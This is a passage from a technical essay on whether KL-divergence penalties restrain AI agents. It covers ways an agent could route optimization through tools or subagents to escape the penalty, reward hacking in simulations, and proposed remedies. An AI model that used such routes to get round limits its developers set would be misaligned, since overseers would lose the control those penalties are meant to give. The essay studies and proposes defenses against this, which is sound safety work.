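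This objection is weaker for the routes that matter most here, because a route's probability under the base policy determines both how many nats it adds and how soon training finds it. If the base policy makes a launch once in a thousand runs, that launch adds 6.9 nats, and a million training runs at that rate would include about a thousand examples. A route with a base probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 nats and has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in those million runs. Routes that add few nats are therefore easy to find, provided that they also earn a reward in the first few attempts.

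A commenter on the essay doubts that a KL penalty does much to restrain long-term plans. The commenter thinks it mainly keeps individual sentences natural, so a model could write paragraphs of beautiful English that lead step by step to blatant cheating. This is possible, since a hundred sentences that each add 0.05 nats come to only 5 nats, and by the end the base policy might continue in the same direction. But the total still limits how far the agent can move from the base policy.

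An agent that plans while it works can choose an approach it hasn't tried before if it predicts that the optimizer will succeed. It may not need to know how the optimizer will do so, just as a client can rely on an accountant without understanding tax law.

### When the base policy imitates people

The most worrying support for the argument is a theorem by Cohen and colleagues that doesn't require the agent to use a tool or subagent. They show that if the base policy predicts what trusted people would do, an agent in a new situation may be able to become a near-perfect optimizer with only limited divergence from that policy.

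Their predictor uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of reasoning that considers every program that makes predictions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and programs gain weight when they predict well. No real computer can carry this out in full, but researchers use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

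Take any goal U, measured from 0 to 1, and any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that comes as close as one likes to the highest score the predictor thinks possible. For the rest of its run, the policy's divergence from the predictor, in nats, is less than

0.69 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d]

Here K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The number s, which determines when the search for a good policy stops, is the target score multiplied by the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. The constant d accounts for the length of the search code.

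To prove this, Cohen and colleagues construct a twin of each program the predictor considers. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, and from then on it predicts that the people will pursue U almost perfectly. Its extra instructions take up K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits. If that total is 30 bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one billionth, of the original's. Evidence from before E can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. When E happens, the predictor must therefore give a probability of at least about one billionth to the people starting to optimize. An agent that does start optimizing adds at most ln(2³⁰), or 20.8 nats, to the KL divergence, however many steps it continues for.

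The people might never behave like that. But the predictor's data on them only covers situations where E hadn't happened, so it can't rule the behaviour out.

More data helps only a little. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching the millionth step, for example, is a new event with a short description. A lifetime budget doesn't solve this either, because an agent that copies the base policy until E happens still has its whole budget left.

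The divergence may not be small in practice. Thirty bits is less than four characters of text, which leaves little room for a search algorithm and a description of a goal. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the limit would be 693 nats. That is far above the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, and it would improve on the direct method in the earlier example only for jobs of more than about 6,600 steps. The true divergence may be lower than the limit, and a real model might have a much shorter way to represent "act like an optimizer". The theorem shows that a fixed divergence can allow an unlimited amount of optimization afterwards, but it gives no reason to think that a tight cap would fail.

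Their experiment with a teacher who learned to say nothing shows the same pattern, in which starting a behaviour uses much of the KL budget and repeating it uses little. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward. The larger budget generally led to simpler and worse teaching. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the 20-nat agents' teaching more complex or unpredictable than the base model's only 4 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the 10-nat agents. It preferred the 10-nat agents' teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 82 per cent of comparisons.

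Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents moved further from real people than from the model. Always doing what a policy does once in 22,000 conversations adds 10 nats. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who stays silent when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, an agent within 10 nats of the model is more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't count any conversations to check it.

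The experiment does not test part of the theory. The theorem relies on a nearly perfect strategy having a short description, namely "search for the best action". Silence was simple for a different reason, and the agents found it by trial and error, without such a search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour, but little evidence about whether a real model's budget would allow a general optimizer.

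### What the cap still covers

A lifetime cap would still offer protection even if all four premises were true, because p, an event's probability under the base policy, already accounts for every run in which the base policy starts an optimizer.

Suppose the base policy starts a certain optimizer once in a thousand runs, and the optimizer causes a disaster in one in a thousand of those runs. Then p, the base policy's chance of disaster, is at least one in a million. An agent that always starts the optimizer adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence and raises the chance of disaster to about one in a thousand. A cap of 6.9 nats would allow a chance as high as 55 per cent. The agent makes disaster about a thousand times as likely without doing any of the optimizer's work itself, but the chance is still far below that limit.

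Suppose instead that the optimizer always causes a disaster. The agent then makes disaster certain with the same 6.9 nats, but the base policy would have caused one at least once in a thousand runs, so it was never safe. The same reasoning applies to the 500-step job. The figure of 52.7 nats assumed that success required getting every step right, which the base policy would do about once in 10²³ runs. Once the program existed, the base policy would succeed at least once in a thousand runs.

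Developers may not know this. If the base policy starts the optimizer once in a thousand runs, they have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no launch in 300 tests. They might then conclude that p is negligible and set a cap that is much too loose. The theorem about the cap would still be correct, but their estimate of p would be wrong.

A quantilizer has a further protection that Armstrong's satisficer lacks. MIRI replies that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target and can follow it every time. A quantilizer has to spread its choices across plans, so if the base policy starts a maximizer once in a thousand runs, a 1 per cent quantilizer does so in at most one run in ten, even if all the plans that start one rank among the best.

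*Mild optimization* explains this by imagining an adversary who can make unlikely outcomes as bad as it wants, as long as the base policy's average harm stays within a limit. If the limit is 1 unit, the adversary could attach 1,000 units of harm to starting the maximizer, since the base policy does that only once in a thousand runs. An agent that always starts the maximizer would suffer all 1,000 units, while the 1 per cent quantilizer would suffer at most 100 because it spreads its choices over more options. Quantilizing protects against bad plans of every kind, including ones that involve no delegation. MIRI's example is an AI meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by increasing deaths from other illnesses. If the base policy would very rarely do that, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it.

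The reply depends on which actions are rare under the base policy. If people start powerful optimizers in one run in fifty, a policy that imitates them will too, and those runs could fill the entire top 1 per cent from which the quantilizer samples. The quantilizer would then delegate every time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base policy. As delegating to AI agents becomes more common, a model trained on ordinary behaviour offers less protection against it.

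### Cheap results and broken guarantees

The argument mixes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that tools and subagents let an agent get strong results at a much lower lifetime KL than if it did the work itself. The second is that they break the guarantee by making some event more likely than the cap should allow.

Tools often do let an agent get results with little KL divergence, and developers usually want this, since tools would be of little use otherwise. So a low lifetime KL shows only that the agent's own outputs were close to what the base policy might have written. The result may not be mild, because a program might have searched a billion possibilities to produce it.

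Tools and subagents can't break the guarantee as long as three assumptions behind the cap hold: one cap covers the agent's whole run, p is the correct probability for a fixed base policy, and programs and people respond to a given message in the same way whichever policy sends it. If any of these assumptions is false, the guarantee can fail.

The simplest case is a KL budget that resets each episode. Suppose building an optimizer adds 20 nats. An agent with 5 nats for a single episode can succeed at most 28 per cent of the time. But if the work divides into four parts of 5 nats each, and each part is still there in the next episode, the agent can finish with certainty in four episodes. After that, it may not have to depart from the base policy at all, because the optimizer is now part of the environment and the base policy might use it too if it started from the same state. A developer who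 measured p with a clean set of files would get a figure that no longer applied once the optimizer existed.

The base policy may also change. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a mathematical language model until just before its performance began to fall, then used that version as the reference for the KL penalty. It reports that this matches practice in long training runs, and that keeping the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly. This gives developers a good practical reason to update the reference. If an earlier round of training has made the model likely to start optimizers, and that model becomes the new reference, the next round's penalty no longer discourages starting them.

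The remaining case is a base policy that is less trustworthy than the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues point out that, unlike with ordinary distance, two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Suppose a careful administrator never deletes the backups, and an imitation of the administrator deletes them 0.5 per cent of the time. By the usual measure of training error, the imitation is only 0.005 nats off. An agent that deletes the backups equally often has no divergence from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the administrator. If divergence from the imitation were capped at 5 nats, an agent could delete the backups about 97 per cent of the time, whether it did so itself or started a program that did.

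## What current AI agents and their training show

Since the start of 2025, developers have published many recipes for training models to use tools. These recipes generally leave the work of tools and subagents out of the training objective, as the argument assumes. But many of them have no KL penalty, so the agents they train have no such penalty to avoid.

### Which words the penalty covers

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the system adds the top three Wikipedia passages to the text, and the model continues writing. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the correct one. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.001.

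They train the model only on the tokens it writes itself, not on the passages. One of their two training algorithms has the KL penalty as a separate term, and they exclude the passages from that term too. They did this to keep training stable, and it worked. Averaged over seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 43 per cent correctly when training skipped the passages and 34 per cent when it didn't.

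Leaving the retrieved passages out of the penalty also gives the correct divergence for the agent, because the search engine returns the same passages for a given query whichever model sent it. A penalty that included the passages would partly measure how differently the two models predict Wikipedia's wording.

One of their test questions asks where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model with search looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then looked up her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. Copying the answer from the search results should add very little to the KL divergence, as with the twelve-digit number that a program had printed.

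Other search agents also leave retrieved documents out of the training loss. *R1-Searcher* (2025) does this with a loss that includes a KL penalty. In *R-Search* (2025), the loss leaves out the documents but includes the evidence that the model writes up from them.

Some training recipes skip even text that the model writes. In *SSRL* (2025), the model acts as its own search engine, writing search results from memory, and it performed better when training skipped those results. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) skips the search queries and code that the model writes to call a tool. A KL penalty that covered only the remaining tokens would miss the command that starts a program, which accounted for all 6.9 nats in the example of the 500-step job.

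### Subagents as part of the environment

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a model that learns to split a job among subagents working in parallel. The subagents are frozen versions of the model from earlier in training. Moonshot trains only the coordinating model, or orchestrator, and treats the subagents' reports like search results, as observations from the orchestrator's environment. This is because training all the models together is unstable, and it is hard to tell which one was responsible when the team succeeds or fails.

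A KL penalty on the orchestrator would therefore not cover anything the subagents do. But these subagents are models closely related to the orchestrator, so they are not the unrestrained optimizers required for the argument to hold. Other systems allow more varied subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as one in which the orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, tools, instructions and underlying model at run time. The orchestrator could then give a task to a model with quite different training.

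Developers also use the reverse arrangement, which the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes. They train a subagent to search, plan or manage memory for a main model. Because the main model is frozen, its KL divergence from its base policy stays at zero, however much the whole system improves.

Moonshot's orchestrator could settle into doing all the work itself, a problem Moonshot calls "serial collapse", so the company added a reward for starting subagents. It added a second reward for subtasks that the subagents finished, to keep the orchestrator from starting subagents with nothing useful to do just to earn the first. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training.

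Moonshot also limited the length of each run in a way that favours delegation. For each stage, Moonshot counted only the orchestrator's steps and those of the longest-running subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents and each takes 20, the run uses 21 steps of its limit. One agent doing the same work alone would use 200. The orchestrator ran more subagents in parallel as training went on, but since Moonshot had rewarded it for doing so, this is poor evidence that agents discover delegation by themselves.

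Little is known about how other companies train orchestrators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, found only one industrial system, K2.5, whose developer had disclosed training its orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot says K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000. OpenAI's Codex also runs coding agents in parallel, but the survey identifies no public training objective for them.

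### How many recipes keep a penalty?

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason at length, has no KL penalty. Its developers argue that such a model will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. They also check answers with a program instead of a reward model, because models often learn to exploit a reward model's errors. This removes one of the usual reasons for a penalty. Their changes raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 per cent. The developers measured the effects of five other changes as they added each one, but did not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

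Several later recipes follow DAPO in omitting the KL penalty, including *UloRL* (2025) for very long answers and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026). *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites DAPO as evidence that models can perform better without the penalty. *Planner-R1* (2025) trains planning agents without one. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it when training a science model because the two graphics processors used did not have enough memory for both the model in training and the frozen copy that the penalty requires.

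Others keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses one in a training stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek found that different subjects benefit from different penalty weights, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), a method for training one model on several kinds of reasoning, also keeps a penalty. These papers aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of developers use one. DAPO's developers complain that the companies with the leading reasoning models conceal important details of their training.

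Tests of the KL penalty have had mixed results. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without it and found no noticeable difference in success. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made errors increase over training on tasks where reward was rare and came only at the end. But that penalty measured divergence from the model version that had produced the latest training data, not from a fixed base policy.

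Moonshot likewise penalizes K2.5 for departing from its previous version, which slows each round of training without limiting the total change. DAPO similarly stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 28 per cent in a round, but the probability could still go from 1 per cent to near certainty in 19 such rounds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty against a base model, the objective makes no reference to that model. Using a tool might still keep the agent closer to its base policy, but the agent would get no reward for staying closer.

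When training does include a KL penalty, its weight can be very small. Search-R1 uses a weight of 0.001, so each nat subtracts one thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. In the earlier example, starting a program instead of taking 500 steps avoided about 46 nats, which at this weight would reduce the penalty by only 0.046. A difference of five percentage points in the chance of a correct answer would change the expected reward by slightly more, 0.05.

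### Do trained models use tools more?

Training usually leads models to use tools more often. Jin and colleagues found that their model searched more as training went on. Chen and colleagues counted the tool calls of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that could use a search engine and run Python code. The table shows results for models that were only prompted to use tools and for models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Scores are percentages, with partial credit on the knowledge questions.

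| Model and type of question | Calls when prompted | Calls after training | Score when prompted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, knowledge | 1.49 | 2.54 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| 3 billion, mathematics | 0.62 | 1.13 | 37.0 | 51.7 |
| 7 billion, knowledge | 2.54 | 2.87 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.96 | 45.5 | 60.2 |

The prompted models already called tools often, which supports the premise that the base policy has a real chance of starting an optimizer, at least for narrow tools such as search engines.

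Training can reduce tool use as well as increase it. On the knowledge questions, the Reinforce++ algorithm reduced the larger model's calls from 2.54 to 2.03, while the AEPO algorithm raised them to 4.52. Their scores were almost the same, at 44.9 and 44.3, so many of AEPO's extra calls probably didn't help. On school arithmetic problems, the larger model scored 90.2 per cent without tools or further training. After training with GRPO, it made 1.08 calls per problem and scored 90.8 per cent.

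Chen and colleagues call this "tool abuse". They think it arises because tools are always available during training and models seldom try a question without them, so training provides little evidence about when a tool is unnecessary. They therefore have the model make at least 2 of every 16 attempts at a question without tools, and they reduce the reward for unnecessary calls, especially on easy questions. A correct attempt that uses two more calls than the correct attempt with the fewest calls keeps about 35 per cent of its reward if 12 of the 16 attempts were correct, but 89 per cent if only two were.

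This method reduced calls by 18 per cent compared with GRPO in the two models above and raised their average scores by 10 and 7 per cent. In the larger model, the whole reduction came from the knowledge questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for unnecessary calls, the average number of calls on one set of those questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the score fell slightly. This is good evidence that training can produce tool calls that don't help.

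Models' overuse of tools is not evidence that they use tools to avoid a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues include such a penalty in their general formula for training agents, but not in the objective their own method maximizes. Their explanation of the overuse doesn't depend on a penalty.

Tool use may also rise simply because tools help models answer correctly. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without a search engine. It answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly with search and 28 per cent without. At their penalty weight, search would have to reduce the KL divergence by about 155 nats per question to provide as strong an incentive as those extra correct answers.

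Some of the benefit required no training. An instruction-following version of the model answered 18 per cent correctly by itself and 30 per cent when the researchers put relevant passages in its prompt. Training that version without search raised its score only to 27 per cent. Adding the passages was environment design, because it left the model's policy unchanged, so the KL divergence was zero. But access to a tool is not always enough. In Chen and colleagues' tests, prompting the larger model to use tools lowered its average mathematics score from 52.6 to 45.5, and the tools helped only after training.

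### Tools that agents make for themselves

The agents in these studies also make some of their own tools, mostly small programs for the task at hand. K2.5 writes Python code to manipulate images, for example to count objects or estimate their size. On ZeroBench, a hard test of visual reasoning, it scored 9 per cent without tools and 11 per cent with them.

Subagents give K2.5 its largest published gains from anything it sets up itself. The orchestrator decides how many subagents to start, when to start them and what each should specialize in. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent alone and 78.4 per cent with subagents. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, subagents raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 and let it reach a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times faster.

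However, most of the gain on BrowseComp doesn't depend on delegation. A single agent that discarded its history when its context window filled up scored 74.9 per cent. Subagents also help partly by reducing how much history the orchestrator holds, because each keeps its own context and sends back only what the orchestrator needs. K2.5 assembles its team of subagents using a framework that Moonshot designed.

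These programs and teams serve a single task, so these results don't test whether tools can last from one task to the next. An agent needs such tools to build an optimizer over several KL budgets or to reuse one program for ten jobs.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test whether a KL penalty makes agents rely on tools, researchers could train the same agent with and without tools at several penalty weights, including zero, and measure the reward it gains per nat of KL divergence. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Jin and colleagues compared training with and without a tool, but at only one penalty weight. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* compared training with and without a penalty, but measured only success. Cohen and colleagues compared two KL budgets for a teacher without tools.

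The researchers would have to make the penalty weights comparable between tasks. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the penalty weight by the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards run from −1 to 1 in DAPO and from 0 to 1 in Search-R1, so a given weight would be half as strong in DAPO as in Search-R1. The researchers would also need to keep the base policy fixed, count every token the agent writes, including its tool calls, and add up the divergence over the whole run.

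Suppose the base policy completes a job with a tool in one run out of ten and by direct work in one run out of a thousand. The tool's result is slightly worse, so it earns a reward of 0.9, while direct work earns 1. An agent that always succeeds with the tool has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy and gains about 0.35 reward per nat over it. An agent without the tool needs a divergence of 6.9 nats to succeed every time and gains 0.14 per nat.

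A higher reward per nat would confirm that tools let agents get good results close to their base policy. It wouldn't show that the penalty had pushed the agent towards the tool. For that, the researchers would need to see how tool use changes with the weight. Under the best policy,

ln(tool runs/direct runs) = ln(the same ratio under the base policy) + (reward with tool − reward for direct work)/λ

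where both ratios count only successful runs. The table gives the share of successful runs that use the tool in the job above, and in a second job with the two routes' rewards and default probabilities swapped.

| λ | Tool is likelier by default, direct work earns more | Direct work is likelier by default, tool earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 7% |
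| 0.1 | 97% | 3% |

Tool use should rise with the penalty weight if the agent uses a tool because it adds few nats of KL divergence, and fall if the agent uses it because it earns more reward. When the tool is both more likely to be used by default and better than working directly, nearly all successful runs will use it at any penalty weight, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. This is probably true of many everyday uses of search engines, so researchers should choose tasks in which working directly gives a slightly better result.

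The formula describes the best policy, but training may never find a route that the base policy seldom takes. Researchers should therefore check that the agent can learn to do the job directly when the penalty's weight is zero. They could also test delegation to subagents by adding a third version of the agent that starts frozen copies of itself. An agent that plans under the penalty at run time would need a separate test.

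The same runs could show where the agent departs from its base policy. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the best policy under a KL penalty to derive a measure of each action's advantage, which is how far the action's value exceeds the value of the situation. The advantage equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the action's new probability to its base probability. If a tool lets the agent avoid a long series of departures, most of the divergence should come from the command that starts the tool, and very little from what the agent writes afterwards.

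## Ways to make the penalty count delegated work

The command that starts a tool can account for most of an agent's KL divergence, however much work the tool then does. Developers could respond by changing what the penalty measures, whose actions it covers, which base policy it uses, or how much behaviour it covers at once. They could also limit how hard the agent optimizes.

### Measuring states instead of actions

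An agent can behave almost normally at every step and still reach a very unusual state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the change in glucose levels is therefore large, even though a penalty on the change in doses is very small.

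They therefore propose penalizing the difference between two occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

They also prove that a penalty on the average divergence between actions can't guarantee that an agent does at least as well as its base policy. In a simplified version of their example, there are two rooms. The agent should stay in the first, but its flawed reward is higher in the second, and it can't go back once it leaves. Suppose the base policy leaves the first room with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. The base policy then spends about half its time in the first room. If the agent leaves with a probability of 2 per cent, it spends about a third of its time there. The average divergence between their actions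 is 0.0013 nats per step, but the divergence between the shares of time they spend in each room is 0.057 nats, over forty times as much.

But the action divergences, discounted in the same way, sum to 0.13 nats, which is more than 0.057. The example is therefore a reason not to average over steps, and it supports Cohen and his colleagues' advice to watch the total.

Laidlaw's group uses occupancy measures to define reward hacking. They call a measured reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive the way people do. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving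 but left the cars behind them waiting.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]/r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of new to old occupancy, averaged under the new policy, minus one. If r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the measured reward rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations.

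Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in five simulations. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
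| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the glucose simulation, the occupancy penalty achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. The occupancy penalty did even better than training on the true reward in the tomato simulation, but achieved only 11 per cent of the improvement in the pandemic simulation. These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty weights using the true reward, which developers can't normally do. The agent had no tools or subagents in any of the simulations.

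### Would this count a tool's work?

For a chatbot that only writes text, measuring divergence over states gives the same penalty as measuring it over actions. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between action distributions. Laidlaw's group expects the two to differ once agents use tools or hold long conversations.

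They will differ, but the KL divergence between occupancy measures can never exceed that discounted sum, for the same reason that grouping runs by outcome can't increase their divergence. Suppose the base policy starts a program once in a thousand runs. If the program works, the base policy reaches whatever it produces in at least one run in a thousand, so an agent that always starts the program still adds only 6.9 nats.

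Measuring states can still remove the advantage of delegating. In the 500-step job, direct work added 52.7 nats because the base policy would almost never get every step right. But if the penalty covers only the finished job, and the program produces the same result, direct work and delegation each add at most 6.9 nats. The agent then has no reason to prefer the program, but only because direct work now adds little to the penalty too.

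Replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence makes more difference than the switch to states. If an agent spends all its time in states where the base policy spends a thousandth of its time, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. With a correlation of 0.8, the measured reward would have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. A chi-squared penalty would discourage an agent from starting a rare optimizer, but it would equally discourage the agent from trying any other rare and useful idea.

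Some alternatives to KL divergence, such as total variation distance, would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that are best for the measured goal become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

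Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate. Laidlaw's method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's, and uses that network's confidence to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this network had too little training, so agents still visited states that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network flagged no such states, but they couldn't rule out that it had missed rare ones. Such estimates are least reliable when a tool puts the world into a new state.

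They also trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, which improved worst-case performance. But developers have to guess the correlation, and the worst-case scores leave out runs that reach states the base policy never visited.

Sometimes no penalty weight makes an honest improvement score highest. Suppose the improvement raises the measured reward by 2 with a divergence of 1, and a hack raises it by 10 with a divergence of 3. The improvement beats the base policy only if the weight is below 2, and beats the hack only if the weight is above 4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this problem in four small grid worlds, comparing a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward. In many cases no weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first. The test considered only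 these three policies, so some weight might still have ranked a more modest improvement first.

### Adding up the divergence of every subagent

A more direct remedy is to measure an agent and its subagents against the same base policy and add their divergences into one total. Lifetime KL is already a sum over steps, so it can include steps taken by any of these processes.

In the 500-step job, suppose the base policy starts a subagent once in a thousand runs, and the subagent by default gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how many nats of KL divergence are needed to make success certain.

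| Route | Agent | Helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does the work | 52.7 | – | 52.7 |
| Subagent, not counted | 6.9 | – | 6.9 |
| Subagent, counted | 6.9 | 52.7 | 59.6 |
| Well-instructed subagent, counted | 6.9 | 5.0 | 11.9 |

When the penalty includes the subagent's divergence, delegating adds slightly more divergence than doing the work directly. With a joint cap of 5 nats, the chance of success through the subagent is at most 9 per cent. Using ten copies would not help either, because they would share the same cap.

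The last row shows that an agent can still reduce the penalty under this rule by putting clear instructions in the command that starts the subagent. The row assumes that these instructions raise the subagent's default success rate to 99 per cent per step, so the subagent hardly has to depart from its default. This is environment design, like leaving running shoes by the door, and developers would usually welcome it. But instructions can also make harmful behaviour likely by default, so the base policy has to be trustworthy whether its instructions come from people or from another AI.

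The rule doesn't cover ordinary programs, such as route planners, because they have no base policy and so no default probabilities for their actions. Developers could instead measure how likely the base policy would have been to write the program's output itself. But a twelve-digit answer would then add 27.6 nats to the penalty, whether it was the result of a harmless multiplication or the password to a bank's server. People give agents calculators and search engines to get outputs the model couldn't have written, so this version of the rule would penalize the intended use of these tools.

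A program can also bring back optimization that the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a thousand subagents each write one answer exactly as the base policy would, so they add nothing to the total, and a short script keeps the answer with the highest score. If the agent itself produced answers with the resulting distribution, its divergence could be as high as 5.9 nats. With subagents, the rule counts only the commands that start them and the script.

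The rule also requires the developer to know the probability of every token that each helper writes. This is possible for copies of the developer's own model, though it requires running the frozen base model alongside them. It is impossible when the helper is a person, and usually impossible when it is a model that another company runs. Someone also has to decide which processes count as subagents, which isn't necessary with the ordinary penalty.

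*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that impact penalties that restrict changes to an agent's own future options have a similar weakness, because those options may not reflect what a subagent can do.

### A base policy that asks for help

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator can give too much probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how those people behave, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of asking for help.

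Suppose there are three plausible hypotheses about a system administrator, under which the chance of deleting the backups is 0, 5 or 10 per cent, and the administrator otherwise keeps them. A cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis, so it never deletes the backups, keeps them 90 per cent of the time, and asks for help the other 10 per cent. An ordinary imitator would average the hypotheses and give deletion some probability, which an agent could exploit. If the cautious imitator is the base policy, an agent with any chance of deleting the backups has an infinite KL divergence from it.

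The guarantee holds because, if the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real people do. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from those people, so any cap on the first also caps the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

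This improves the estimate of p, the probability of an event under the base policy, but it doesn't count a tool's work. If the administrator runs search programs every day, the agent can run them too, with little divergence and no limit on how much they search. The agent still can't cause a disaster that the administrator would never cause, directly or through a program, but it can cause one that the administrator might cause by starting the wrong program.

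The drawback is that people have to be available to answer. Cohen and his coauthors cite an earlier theorem showing that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over an infinite run. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but there could still be a lot of them. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the theorem would hold, and the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

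To be confident that the set includes the correct hypothesis, one also has to keep hypotheses that look very unlikely. The threshold must be lower than the starting weight of the correct hypothesis multiplied by the acceptable chance of error. If the shortest program that describes the administrator is 1,000 bits long, that starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The hypotheses in a set that broad will disagree a lot until there is enough data to resolve their disagreements.

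Nobody has tested the method at scale because the exact version, which has to consider every possible program, cannot be computed. Cohen's group knows of no practical approximation that keeps the guarantee. Developers could instead train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since models trained in similar ways may share a mistake. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

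### Limits on whole runs

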